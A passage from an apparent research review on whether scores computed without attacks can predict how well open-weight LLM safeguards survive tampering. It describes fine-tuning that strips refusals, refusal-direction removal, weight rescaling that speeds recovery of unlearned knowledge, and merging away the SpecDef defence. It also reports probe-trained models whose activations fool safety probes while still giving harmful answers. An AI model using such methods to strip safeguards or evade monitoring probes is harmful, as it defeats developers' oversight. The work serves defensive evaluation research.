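After training on 200 examples, every model except Gemma answered all the harmful requests. Gemma answered 68% on average over three runs, ranging from 48% to 80%, and had the lowest fragility score of the seven.

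The main claim concerns the five models that answered no more than 10% of the requests before fine-tuning. The score correctly identified the most durable of these, but a random guess would do so one time in five. The test would need 20 models to bring that probability down to 5%. Correctly predicting the full order of the five models would be much stronger evidence, since a random order would be right only once in 120 times. This wasn't possible because the other four models tied at 100%.

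Even Gemma's advantage depends on the size of the training set. Gemma still refused some harmful requests after training on 200 examples, but it answered all of them after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150. An attacker could therefore use 10 examples instead of 200. Under a threat model that allows any of these training runs, all seven models are equally fragile, because each answers 100% of harmful requests in its worst case.

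The most durable model also changes with the number of examples. It was Qwen-2.5-3B with 10 examples and Tulu with 25, even though Tulu has the highest fragility score of the seven. These differences are only two or three answers out of 50, in single runs. The result at five examples fits the score better, because Tulu answered 80% of the requests and the other four initially safe models answered at most 4%, but this again depends on one model out of five.

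An attack that breaks nearly every model reveals little about which models are more durable. This attack did unusual damage for LoRA training on harmless data, or the grading counted too many answers as unsafe. By comparison, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that Guo and colleagues trained with LoRA on 100 harmless examples answered at most 2.5% of harmful requests unsafely. Those versions had received extra safety training, which may explain part of the gap. A milder attack could produce larger differences between models for the score to predict.

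### Lower-scoring models without a test

Three models in the ranking score lower than Gemma: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 (1.279), Yi-1.5-9B-Chat (0.962) and Mistral-Nemo-12B (0.160). Lee and colleagues did not fine-tune any of them. If the score predicts durability, these models should resist fine-tuning at least as well as Gemma. The attack is small enough that someone could check this quickly.

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 would be a poor test, though, because it has little safety to lose. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a StrongREJECT score of 0.73 for it on direct harmful requests before any tampering. Yi may also fail the 10% limit for an initially safe model, since Lee and colleagues included it in a separate analysis restricted to models that refused between 30% and 90% of requests. Mistral-Nemo is the most interesting case because its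 fragility score is far below the others. If it starts out safe and then loses its refusals as easily as the Qwen models, that would be strong evidence against the fragility score.

Which models score low may depend on how the score treats depth. The score is summed over layers, so deeper models score higher for the same pattern of activations. Dividing each published score by the sum of that model's depth weights would put the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B below Gemma and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 above Gemma. Among the seven models in the fine-tuning test, Gemma would still have the lowest score.

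The published scores may not be sums, however. In a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B, the depth weights total 16.5, so a score of 1.597, if it is a sum, implies an average contribution of about 0.1 per layer before depth weighting. Yet Lee and colleagues report a separation of 3.23 for this model on prompts not used to find the direction. Either the chosen direction hardly separates the prompts at most layers, or the ranking uses some kind of average.

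Lee and colleagues limit their claim to one kind of harmless LoRA training, English prompts and a small, mixed group of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They left the Qwen3 models out of the ranking because those models' activations depend on whether "thinking" mode is on. The method also can't rate a model whose developer has not released a matching base version.

### How CoFi works

Ataee and Triantafillou call their sensitivity score for unlearned models Concept Fisher, or CoFi. It is one part of TRIAGE, their framework for evaluating unlearning. CoFi uses gradients as well as activations, but it likewise needs no fine-tuning. For a weight $\theta_i$, a set of texts $C$ and the model's prediction error $\mathcal{L}$, the sensitivity is

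$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

The score is the relative change from the original weights $\theta$ to the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert} \times 100\%$$

Ataee and Triantafillou compute the score for three kinds of text: the hazardous material the model should forget, related material it should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. A well-targeted change should mainly affect the hazardous material.

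They use the change on general text to detect collapse. They class a model as collapsed if this change exceeds 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two changes. After RMU, the change was 0.24% on general text and 7.05% on hazardous text, a ratio of 0.03. After gradient ascent, it was 15.26% on general text and at most 6.86% on the other two, a ratio of 2.2. They based the 0.75 threshold on a gap in their own results, so it may need adjusting for other models.

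This separates models that resist an attack from models that recover little because they have collapsed, but a general benchmark can too. The three collapsed Llama models in the attack test scored between 24% and 27% on general questions, compared with 66% for the original model and the 25% expected from guessing.

Collapse doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail to recover the knowledge, either. Gradient ascent reduced another model, Zephyr-7B-β, to chance on both hazardous and general questions, and TRIAGE classed it as collapsed. The attack still raised its accuracy on hazardous questions by 16.5 percentage points.

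### Recovery and the amount forgotten

CoFi had a correlation of 0.65 with recovery across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. This would make a large change on hazardous text a sign of fragility. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked each version by training it with LoRA on 50 hazardous documents for five epochs.

Only five of the models had lost a measurable amount of knowledge and still worked. The table gives their average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, which was 57.0% for the original model.

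| Unlearning method | CoFi change on hazardous text (%) | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43 | 26.3 | 56.5 |
| RMU | 7.05 | 29.4 | 56.8 |
| SimNPO | 6.56 | 38.8 | 56.1 |
| NPO | 6.06 | 40.2 | 56.2 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

None of the five resisted the attack, and all returned to within one percentage point of the original model. The amount each recovered differed because each had lost a different amount, with Adaptive RMU losing the most and DPO the least.

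Accuracy before the attack therefore predicts the order of recovery perfectly. CoFi does much worse. Its rank correlation with recovery across these five models is −0.3, recalculated from the published values. The positive figure of 0.65 depends on the other six models.

The results for Qwen3-32B fit the correlation less well. After NPO, the CoFi change on hazardous text was about 10%, but the attack raised accuracy by only 0.1 points because NPO hadn't lowered it. After Adaptive RMU, the change was only 0.8%, which TRIAGE treats as no real change, yet the attack raised accuracy by 6 points, the largest recovery for that model.

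CoFi also saves no time in this experiment. A full TRIAGE evaluation takes two to three hours per model, partly because it includes a slower measure of curvature. The attack is probably much faster, since it lasts only about 63 steps and Ataee and Triantafillou's 500-step unlearning runs took 10 to 15 minutes. CoFi might save time compared with running a large sweep of attack settings, but they tested only one. They suggest using TRIAGE to find models that need further testing, and don't claim that a large CoFi change guarantees durable removal.

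### Safety trained through probes

A developer might try to make a safeguard last by training the activations directly. The team behind *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and estimate whether its answer is harmful. They began with a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. At each step, the model answered some prompts, the probes scored every token, and the researchers updated the model to minimise

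$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer tokens, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $z_k$ is the score from probe $k$, which is positive when the probe detects harm. The last term penalises changes to the model's behaviour on harmless text.

When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the first term fell to zero but the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40. The activations had moved to the side the probes classified as safe, while the model went on giving harmful answers. Training a model to get a good activation score can therefore improve the score without making the model safe. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, harmfulness fell substantially.

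They then tried to undo this safety in two ways. They searched for refusal directions and removed them, a more thorough version of what Lee and colleagues did at a single layer. They also ran LoRA fine-tuning on 400 conversations, with three random seeds. The table compares the StrongREJECT scores of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct with those of a model trained using 16 continuously updated probes. The starting scores differ slightly because the researchers used two versions of the grader.

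| Tampering | Ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct | Probe-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal directions | 0.09 → 0.76 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| 400 harmless conversations | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.83 |
| 400 conversations, 20% harmful | 0.11 → 0.86 | 0.09 → 0.66 |
| 400 harmful conversations | 0.11 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.75 |

The probe-trained model looks far more durable than the other model when an attacker removes refusal directions, but far less durable when someone fine-tunes it on harmless conversations. When the fine-tuning data also includes harmful examples, both models lose most of their safety, though the probe-trained one keeps slightly more. A single durability score could not rank these two models correctly for every kind of tampering.

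The probe-trained model may resist the removal of refusal directions because it rarely refuses. When asked how to make a bomb, one such model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Harmless fine-tuning easily undid the training. The researchers suggest this happened because they had added the safety as a small LoRA update to a model without refusals, and further training overrode it. They have not tested this explanation.

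The result also weakens one possible argument for Gemma's durability, which is that Gemma kept refusing when Lee and colleagues removed directions from its activations. The probe-trained model did well on a similar test but then lost its safety after 75 steps of harmless training.

Clear separation between harmful and harmless answers in a model's activations is not a reliable sign of safety either. The researchers trained new probes to tell the two apart. These probes ranked a harmful example above a harmless one 89% of the time for the Llama model without refusals and 87% of the time for the version trained with 16 probes, although the models' StrongREJECT scores on direct harmful requests were 0.76 and 0.05, respectively.

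## What theory says about predicting an attack from the released model

The scores for weights and activations are supported mainly by correlations across small groups of models. A theory that derived the course of an attack from the released model would be a firmer basis for prediction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, released in February 2026, attempts this for cases where training on harmless data makes a model stop refusing.

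### How harmless training could reach a safeguard

The theory measures safety as the average log-probability that a model gives to the answers its developers want, such as refusals. After a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in the weights. If $F$ has a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, safety depends almost entirely on a few directions of weight change.

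Harmless training might seem safe if its gradient $g$ points away from those few directions. But the gradient turns as the weights move. After training for a time $t$ in very small steps,

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning error. Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $Hg$ can have one.

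The theory requires safety to depend on few directions, the initial gradient to nearly miss them, and the turning of the gradient to push the model into them with a strength of at least $\gamma$. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows with $t^2$. Since the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, it is at least about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

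Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so a model could seem fine for a while and then appear to collapse suddenly.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but most people fine-tune with AdamW and steps of ordinary size. It also assumes the model starts at its best possible level of safety, though an appendix relaxes this assumption.

A bigger problem is that the proof leaves an error term that can grow with $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for short times. If all the constants equal 1, the predicted damage at $t = 0.1$ is 0.0000125, and the possible error is 80 times as large, at 0.001. A more careful treatment of the error might establish the fourth-power law, but the published proof doesn't. The experiments don't test the law, because they don't track how the damage grows during training.

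The law also describes accidental damage better than a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose data whose gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start. In that case, the same theory predicts that damage grows with $t^2$, which is faster at first than under the law.

### What a developer can measure before training

Estimating $F$ takes only the released model and some safe answers. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* used 100 answers, compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and found a few dominant eigenvalues in every layer. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, so some concentration was unavoidable, but the eigenvalues also fell sharply within those 100.

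Checking whether the initial gradient misses the sensitive directions requires the fine-tuning data but no training. The strength $\gamma$ is harder to get. The paper suggests estimating it before training to assess the risk, but calls the necessary curvature calculations computationally prohibitive. That may be too pessimistic, because the condition needs only the product $Hg$, which two gradients can approximate:

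$$Hg \approx \frac{g(\theta + hg) - g(\theta)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$. The paper reports no such estimate, and the result would apply only to one set of training data.

Instead, the team computed the Overlap Score after fine-tuning two small models on seven datasets, and had another model rate the fine-tuned models' harmfulness from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmless datasets, such as dialogue summaries, from bad medical or risky financial advice. It didn't clearly flag 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on these instructions raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 3.70, about as much as the medical advice did. With LoRA, the score wasn't clearly related to harmfulness.

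Guo and colleagues measured curvature before and after fine-tuning, using the largest eigenvalue of $F$ in each block of weights as a measure of sharpness. Safety training made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about a hundred times flatter through most of the network. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still broke its refusals, although the same change in the weights should affect refusals less in a flatter model. By then, sharpness in part of the last layer had risen by a factor of 11.2 for refusals, compared with 1.2 for science questions. A tester could see this difference only after fine-tuning had broken the refusals.

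The initial flatness may partly reflect the model's confidence. Suppose a model refuses with probability $p$ and otherwise complies. The squared gradient of its log-probability of refusing is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, so raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 makes it a hundred times smaller. Guo and colleagues measured sharpness on examples from the safety-training set, where the model was probably very confident. Low sharpness there may be only weak evidence about what happens once the weights have moved.

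One measurement made before training did predict some of the damage. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient of harmful data. When they trained the model that had received 256 safety examples on the 100 harmless examples with the weakest match, it answered 54.2% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 83.0% after training on 100 random examples. A second ranking method was less reliable. For the model with more safety training, the examples this method rated safer did more damage than random ones. Both methods rate the danger of a dataset, which an attacker can choose, rather than the durability of a model.

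### Recovery time and certificates

A developer might want a guarantee, for example that no permitted attack can succeed in fewer than 1,000 steps. In October 2026, a team led by Domenic Rosati, who had also led the work on RepNoise, proved a limit on such guarantees. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the recovery time $\tau(\theta; A)$ as the number of updates that attack $A$ needs to bring the error on its data down to a chosen threshold. A certificate is a rule $B$ that turns a score $s(\theta)$ into a number of steps such that

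$$B(s(\theta)) \le \tau(\theta; A)$$

for every model in a stated class and every attack in a stated family. A rule that holds for 99% of the models isn't a certificate.

Suppose two models have the same score, but one recovers in 280 steps and the other in 25. A certificate based on that score has to give both the same number, so it can't promise more than 25 steps. The same reasoning applies to function-preserving rescaling, which changes a model's weights without changing any of its outputs. If a score stays the same under every such rescaling $r$, then

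$$B(s(\theta)) \le \min_r\, \tau(r(\theta); A)$$

The guarantee can be no longer than the recovery time of the fastest rescaled version, but it could still be useful if even that version recovered slowly.

A model with only two weights shows why recovery times can differ so much. Let its output be $f = abx$ for an input $x$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(8, \tfrac18)$ have the same product, so the outputs are identical. If $\ell'$ is the rate at which the error changes with the output, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

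$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\ell'\,b\,x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,\ell'\,a\,x$$

To first order, the output then changes by

$$\Delta f \approx bx\,\Delta a + ax\,\Delta b = -\eta\,\ell'\,x^2\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

The sum $a^2 + b^2$ is 2 for $(1, 1)$ and about 64 for $(8, \tfrac18)$, so the first step changes the rescaled model's output about 32 times as much as the original's.

An attacker could produce the same first step from $(1, 1)$ by using a learning rate 32 times higher. Rescaling has a smaller effect on the first step with AdamW. Its first update is about the same size for every weight, so the change in output depends on $|a| + |b|$, which rises only about fourfold. In a large model, however, rescaling changes how quickly some parts learn relative to others, and an attacker can't always reproduce that by adjusting a single learning rate.

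Rosati and colleagues tested the effect of rescaling weights on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model that had unlearned how to tell world news from business news. In each attention layer, the model compares tokens by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying all the query weights by 32 and dividing all the key weights by 32 left these comparisons unchanged, but it cut the training needed to recover the unlearned ability from 280 steps to 25.

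This result comes from one seed. The researchers tried three learning rates, and the highest was the fastest for both versions, so a still higher rate might have narrowed the gap. Even so, missing knowledge alone can't explain why the unlearned model originally needed 280 steps, because a pretrained model that had never learned the task needed about 75. After rescaling, the unlearned model was faster than that pretrained model.

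The paper is mainly about whether removing information guarantees durability. It measures information as mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the correct answer always equals the input, which is either −1 or 1, and a model outputs $ax$ with $a = 0$. The output is always 0, so it reveals nothing about the correct answer. Yet one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 1, moves $a$ to 1 and makes every answer correct. A certificate based only on zero information therefore can't guarantee that an attack needs more than one step.

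Information can also remain after the behaviour has almost gone. In another of the paper's constructions, a model with one weight trains on a harmful example labelled −1 or 1, then on harmless examples labelled 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 50 harmless examples, the weight ends at about −0.0005 or 0.0005. The output is almost zero, but its sign still shows whether the harmful label was −1 or 1.

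### How far this undercuts Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues claimed that filtering builds a tamper-resistant safeguard into a model, mainly because their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on biology text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that August, describes curating training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep modified models benign.

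Rosati and colleagues took the filtered and unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter models from that study and rescaled their query and key weights. They then trained each model for 293 steps on questions from the WMDP biology test, using plain gradient descent at one learning rate, and held out 100 questions. The table gives averages over three seeds, except for the step counts, which are medians. The scale is the number they multiplied the query weights by.

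| Model | Scale | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions (%) | Final accuracy, new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also slowed the unfiltered model so much that it looked more durable than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

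Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, although the gap had been almost 15 points before rescaling. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so neither gap is precise.

They also did not report a run with a sped-up unfiltered model. An attacker can rescale either model, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. If a scale of 8 also sped up the unfiltered model, much of the original gap could return.

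The attack was also very different from 10,000 steps of training on biology text. A model that trains on multiple-choice questions can learn to pick the longest answer, which scores 46%, slightly more than the filtered model reached without rescaling. The questions that O'Brien and colleagues had screened for guessability would better show how much biology the models had learned.

The most convincing part of the result is that the slowed unfiltered model took longer to recover than the filtered model, even though no knowledge had been removed from the unfiltered one. Slow recovery under one fixed attack therefore isn't enough to show that knowledge is missing.

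An ordinary change in learning rate also weakens the claim about step counts. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked the filtered model without rescaling it. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the model reached only 47.6% on WMDP biology after 510 steps, but at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ it passed 60% after about 126 steps. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B model took 10 steps at the higher rate, so filtering may still have slowed the attack, though the two models also differ in other ways.

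Filtering could still plausibly slow an attack. But the 10,000-step result applies to the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and it doesn't establish a minimum for all fine-tuning.

### Which scores change under rescaling

The formulas for the attack-free scores suggest how each would respond to rescaling, though this is an inference and not a published test. Suppose a developer multiplies a released model's query weights by 8 and divides its key weights by 8, but leaves the original or base model used for comparison unchanged.

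| Score | Effect of rescaling | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | None, if the random changes are proportional to each matrix | Any guarantee is limited by the fastest rescaled version |
| Geometric Fragility Score | None | Any guarantee is limited by the fastest rescaled version |
| Distance from the original model | Changes | A developer can increase it without changing any output |
| FRAG | Changes | The same unlearning can receive different scores |
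| CoFi | Changes | It can report a large change when no output has changed |

VISAGE stays the same because its random changes scale with the weights. The Geometric Fragility Score uses the activations passed between layers, which this rescaling doesn't alter. FRAG would also stay the same if the developer rescaled the original model in the same way and computed the score one matrix at a time, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on overall scale.

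In the two-weight example, moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(8, \tfrac18)$ changes the ratio of the squared gradients from 1:1 to 1:4,096. CoFi would report a change of about 4,500% for every kind of text. The model would count as collapsed under the TRIAGE criteria, although its outputs would be identical.

Scores that change under rescaling don't avoid the underlying problem, because an attacker can rescale the model before training it. A guarantee against such an attacker can't exceed the shortest recovery time among the versions of the model the attacker can reach.

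A change in the score is useful only if it tracks the change in recovery time. Distance can mislead, since a score based on distance from $(1, 1)$ would make $(8, \tfrac18)$ look more durable even though gradient descent changes that model's output faster. The largest Fisher eigenvalue works better in this example because it is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which determines the size of the first change in output.

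A score can be useful for prediction even if it guarantees nothing. It only has to work on the models people release, and most of those are trained in ordinary ways, without deliberate rescaling. If their weights have similar scales, a score that ignores scale might rank them well. Rosati and colleagues present their result as a limit on certification, not as evidence that filtering or unlearning is useless.

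A prediction made from the released model would become less reliable if developers had a reason to manipulate the test. They could change an unfiltered model's query and key weights in one pass to make it look more durable under a standard attack, and an attacker could reverse the change just as easily.

### Rescaling as a defence

The February paper on convergence-rate control had already tried to protect models by rescaling. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate is too high for the curvature of the error. In the two-weight example with $x = 1$ and squared error, the highest stable learning rate near a solution is $2/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 1 for the original weights $(1, 1)$ and about 0.03 for the rescaled weights $(8, \tfrac18)$. The rescaled model therefore learns faster than the original at a rate of 0.01 but becomes unstable at 0.1.

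Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef that pushes models much further into the unstable range. It changes a matrix's singular values, which describe how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In five randomly chosen layers, SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values by a large factor and adds a layer that cancels the effect on the output. Modifying ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds.

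They tested it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. With a factor of 10,000, fine-tuning at each of five learning rates didn't recover the biology, and within about 10 to 13 steps it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten earlier defences failed when the researchers varied the learning rate. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, RepNoise lasted about 33 steps and TAR about 66.

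SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so ordinary users couldn't adapt the model. It is also easy to undo because, as the paper acknowledges, an attacker can merge each extra layer with the layer it compensates for.

The researchers also proved more generally that, under the paper's assumptions, an attacker can get around any defence that relies only on slowing training through curvature. The attacker spreads a large singular value $M$ over $k$ layers so that each has a value of only $M^{1/k}$. For example, a factor of a million becomes 100 in each of three layers. The model's size grows roughly in proportion to $k$, but the required $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the defender's factor.

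In one test, SpecDef multiplied singular values in a single layer by a billion. After the attacker added three layers, the model passed 60% on WMDP biology in 30 steps. Undoing the defence took more resources when it covered every layer of a model with 360 million parameters. With a factor of 10 million, the attacker needed about ten times as many parameters, but the time per training step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A curvature score could therefore rate a protected model as extremely durable even though an attacker could remove the defence with modest extra resources.

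The same group has since worked on restricting the effect to particular kinds of data, in *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (2026). Rosati and colleagues note in their October paper that the guarantees in this line of work depend on specified assumptions about the attack.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that estimating curvature directly takes too much computation for this approach to scale. Their method also tries to place the model on a plateau, where the error on harmful data hardly changes and gradients give little guidance. They report strong resistance to fine-tuning on purely harmful data, with most of the model's usefulness intact. The February paper gives a reason to test this resistance with high learning rates, since an attacker can take larger steps in flat regions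 without making training unstable.

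## What a score would have to show to replace attacks

A developer who releases a model based on its durability score, without running a fine-tuning attack, is using the score as a substitute for the attack. Other fields have tried to replace slow or expensive tests with quicker measurements, and their failures suggest what requirements a durability score would have to meet.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

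Clinical trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that researchers can take long before they know whether patients live longer. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out a criterion for when this is valid. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the outcome that matters. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to satisfy

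$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Once doctors know the surrogate $S$, knowing which treatment a patient received shouldn't help them predict the outcome $T$ any better. A correlation between $S$ and $T$ isn't enough, because a treatment can improve the surrogate and harm the patient in some other way.

Two drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did this. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. CAST compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo, so the death rate more than doubled even though the surrogate had improved.

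For durability, the treatment is the defence, the surrogate is the score and the outcome is the result of an attack. FRAG doesn't meet Prentice's criterion, because knowing which defence was used still helps a lot in predicting the result of an attack, even when the score is known. On the smaller Llama model, NPO and RMU have almost the same FRAG, but recovery is more than three times as large after RMU as after NPO.

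### CLEVER and Goodfellow's objection

Image classifiers have had an attack-free score since 2018. An attacker tries to make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it slightly, and researchers usually measure robustness by the smallest change that an attack can find. A better attack might find a smaller one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, which estimates how small a successful change could be without running an attack. Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's output for the correct label minus its output for the label the attacker wants, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $g$ near the image $x$. No change smaller than

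$$\frac{g(x)}{L}$$

can then produce the attacker's label, as long as it stays within the region where $L$ applies. Nobody can check the slope at every nearby point, so CLEVER samples 500 batches of 1,024 points, records the steepest slope in each batch, and extrapolates from those 500 values to the overall maximum. That takes 512,000 gradient calculations for each image and target label, so an attack-free score isn't necessarily cheap.

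Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with two attacks on 11 networks. The average CLEVER score was usually below the size of the changes the attacks found, as a lower bound should be. But for one network, Inception-v3, the score was too high on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label. On those images, the stronger attack succeeded with a change smaller than the score.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He described a simple way to fool the score, which is to add a step that rounds every pixel to one of about 255 levels. The classifier would work as before, but its output would change in tiny jumps, with a slope of zero almost everywhere else. CLEVER's samples would nearly all land on the flat parts, so the score would rate a fragile classifier as extremely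 robust. Attacks that follow the gradient fail for the same reason, so CLEVER can go wrong in the same cases as the attacks it was supposed to replace. Goodfellow added that someone who gets a good score can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the estimate is wrong.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that a tester can skip the rounding step when calculating slopes. They tried this on a large network and found that coarse rounding lowered its average score from 0.142 to 0.102 when the target was the runner-up label. They also said CLEVER is for designers who know how their own network processes an image. This answers the objection about rounding well, but it only works when the tester knows which step is hiding the gradients.

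A durability score based on gradients or curvature could fail in the same way. SpecDef changes a model's curvature enormously by adding layers, but an attacker can merge those layers away. A tester who didn't notice them would overrate the model's durability.

### Judging a predictor by its worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, tested 24 numbers that are supposed to predict how much worse a trained network will do on new data than on its training data. They trained pairs of small image classifiers that differed in one setting, such as depth, learning rate or the number of training images. Each setting had 10 random seeds. For each pair of settings $e$, they calculated how often a measure put the two networks in the wrong order, and then judged the measure by

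$$\max_{e}\ \text{error}(e)$$

An earlier study had averaged over the pairs of settings. Some of the 24 measures did well on average, but each had at least one pair that it got wrong every time.

FRAG has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its strong overall correlation hides its failure to rank the dense methods.

Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the networks differed by no more than the noise. Of 4,000 comparisons that varied a network's width, only 328 were left. Durability tests need the same filter. Four of the five initially safe models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned ended in a tie, so six of the 10 possible pairs had no order for a score to predict, and the other four all involved Gemma.

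Testing the worst case can also show where a measure is safe to use. Most of the 24 measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training data, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing depth. A durability score might similarly work for comparing versions of one model with different amounts of safety training, but fail for comparing different defence methods.

### Predicting one attack from another

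*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the problem of durability by testing whether attacks that change a model's weights or activations can predict the success of attacks that change only the prompt. The researchers applied eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which produced 64 versions, and added a published TAR model. They then tried 11 attacks on each model.

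On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed attacks that it hid from everyone on the team except its own staff. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. A good way to test a durability score would be to do the same, using attacks kept secret from the people making the prediction.

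Predicting the results of attacks with an attack-free score would be harder than what Che and colleagues did, which was to use a more invasive attack to predict a less invasive one. In their study, fine-tuning on hazardous or closely related biology text followed a different pattern from the other attacks, and full fine-tuning and LoRA also differed from each other. They repeated the study for refusals with only nine models and found no clear correlation between the results of tampering attacks and prompt attacks.

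### Measuring the cost of recovery

Under a strong sweep, nearly every known model ends up harmful, so the final harmfulness score leaves little for a durability score to predict. The cost of getting there varies more. Let $p(a)$ be the share of random seeds for which attack $a$ makes the model harmful enough to count as a success while keeping 90% of its usefulness. The cheapest way to remove the safeguard then costs, on average,

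$$C(M) = \min_{a \in T} \frac{\text{cost}(a)}{p(a)}$$

A one-hour attack that works for one seed in five takes five hours on average to succeed. If a two-hour attack always works, $C(M)$ is at most two hours. $C(M)$ should include data as well as computation, since an attacker may find it harder to collect hazardous examples than to rent a chip.

A sweep can only give an upper limit on $C(M)$, because an attack outside the sweep may need fewer resources. Models also need to be safe and useful before the attack. Six of the 11 models used to calculate CoFi's correlation had either kept the hazardous knowledge or stopped working properly, so they would not qualify.

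The published tests fall well short of this. For their main correlation, Chen and colleagues attacked each checkpoint using one pass through the data, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and one random seed. In PATCHER's own tests, most of its protection disappeared when the learning rate was raised fivefold, so a score that matches results at one low rate may be a poor predictor of results across a sweep.

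### New defences and new attacks

A developer will want to use a score on defences that didn't exist when the score was designed, so the test should hold out whole families of defences. If researchers split checkpoints at random, nearly identical models from the same training run can end up on both sides of the split, and the score will seem to generalise better than it does. The FRAG test held out FRP but not Selective Pruning, which belongs to the same family.

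A score would also have to be tested against attacks that weren't used to design it. Researchers could design a score using LoRA results and then test it against full fine-tuning on different data, with some attacks chosen by an outside team. The probe-trained Llama model that resisted the removal of refusal directions but not fine-tuning on harmless data would be a useful test case.

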